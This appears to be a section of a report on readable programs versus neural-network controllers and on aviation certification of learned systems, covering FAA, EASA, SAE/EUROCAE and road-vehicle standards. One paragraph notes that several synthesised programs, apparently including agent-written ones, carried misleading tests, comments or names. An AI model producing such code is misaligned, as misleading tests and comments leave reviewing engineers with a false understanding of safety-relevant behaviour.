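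Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers behind the theorem on optimal programs for mazes, made a well-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black-box model can't be right everywhere, because if it were, it could replace the model. She also disputes that readable models must be less accurate, especially when the inputs are structured and meaningful. If a readable model performs as well as a black box, there is little reason to accept the black box.

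Rudin claims, in effect, that G in the break-even rule is often close to zero. Rudin was writing mainly about decisions such as bail and medical treatment, where a model makes one prediction per case. For controllers, the claim holds on some tasks and fails on others. The decision tree for Swimmer lost none of its teacher's return, while the one for HalfCheetah lost 44%. With programs written by coding agents, the claim now holds on more tasks.

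One objection is that readable code can be wrong and give its readers false confidence. The Flappy Bird, Pong and scheduling programs all had misleading tests, comments or names, and an engineer who approved them after a quick reading would have misunderstood them. Readability reduces failures only if somebody reads the code carefully, checks their understanding against how it behaves and has the authority to change it.

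Many engineers consider the form of a controller secondary. In *Certifying the Future*, an Autonomy Global trade article on aviation, a speaker named Ford says that "the pilot doesn't care whether it's a neural network or conventional software" and that assurance should depend on a feature's behaviour and its effect on safety.

This position is compatible with a preference for programs. When programs and networks must meet the same standard of evidence, a program often meets it with less work, since an engineer can trace its rules and prove limits on its output. The views differ when a network has strong evidence, such as a proof and a long service record. By Ford's standard, the network should then be acceptable, even if a readable alternative exists.

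### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation regulators require more evidence when a failure could cause more harm. They use five design assurance levels, which classify the effect of a failure as catastrophic (A), hazardous (B), major (C), minor (D) or having no effect on safety (E).

The FAA's 2024 roadmap explains why learned systems are difficult to fit into this process. Engineers normally derive detailed requirements for each component from the requirements for the whole aircraft, and can trace each part of the design back to its purpose. They can't trace a network with thousands of weights this way because nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves.

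A synthesised program only partly solves the problem, because its rules are explicit but a search chose them. For example, no requirement led to the target engine speed of 0.44 in the TORCS program. An engineer could write the missing requirements afterwards and check each line against them, which would be impractical for a network. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the European regulator distinguishes systems that draw their own conclusions from traditional programs whose rules people wrote. It isn't obvious which group a program found by an automatic search belongs to.

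The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. It wants companies to start with low-risk functions and with networks that stop learning before they enter service. In 2024 it estimated that agreed methods for learned systems in highly critical roles might be possible in three to five years. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts.

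The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is starting with general standards. At a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) described the evidence it expects:

- a definition of the system's function and of the conditions in which it may operate
- training data that represent those conditions
- tests in normal, abnormal and extreme situations
- evidence that the system copes with new data and small disturbances
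- explanations suited to users, organisations and authorities
- a realistic role for the people who supervise it
- monitoring after the system enters service

None of this requires a controller to be a program. But Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would at first accept machine-learning components only outside levels A and B, and only if they were trained by supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. That excluded networks trained by reinforcement learning. A decision tree copied from such a network is hard to classify, because the tree learns from examples but the network learned from rewards.

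In June 2026, EASA published a non-binding draft that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations with no person present (EASA, 2026). According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft allows an independent oversight system to replace a human supervisor, a role similar to a Simplex monitor's. The same post describes a proposal under which a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure would be catastrophic. This would bring EASA's process closer to the break-even rule.

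The binding rules are further behind. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

### The joint standard and the rules for road vehicles

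American and European manufacturers would like to follow one process for both regulators. Two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are jointly writing a standard for this purpose, known as ARP6983 or ED-324. It describes how to manage training data, train and check a model, and confirm that the version installed on the aircraft still behaves like the one the engineers tested.

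According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the group has not agreed on guidance for A and B. They expected this edition in mid-2026, but the page for EUROCAE's working group, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning has a target of June 2027.

The FAA is concerned that the draft focuses on how a company develops a model and gives too little attention to the finished product. The agency wants evidence about the trained model, including its expected error and its sensitivity (how much the output changes when an input changes slightly). The 2018 proof about sudden changes in the TORCS accelerator is this kind of evidence.

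Road vehicles follow different standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a camera misreading a shadow. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI. UL 4600, which the aviation group also consulted, requires a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. These standards leave the choice between a program and a network to the manufacturer.

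### Learned systems close to service

The aviation systems nearest to routine use advise a pilot, who stays in control. Collins Aerospace trained a compact neural network to recommend cruising altitudes, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA approved a method for showing that the network meets its requirements. The company chose this function partly because it is low-risk (level D) and the pilot can ignore the recommendation.

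Collision avoidance is closer to safety-critical control. According to the FAA's roadmap, ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, uses risk models developed through machine learning. These replaced the rules that engineers had designed around particular scenarios in the older TCAS. Aviation has therefore already moved from a hand-designed decision procedure to a learned one where mistakes can kill people, although the learning took place before the system entered service.

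Researchers are also preparing arguments for more critical uses. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* sets out a safety argument for a neural network at level A. Its framework requires a developer to show that a system has the right purpose, fulfils it correctly and has no unacceptable side effects. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) finds that it is still uncertain how to use learned systems for flight control itself and certify them with confidence.
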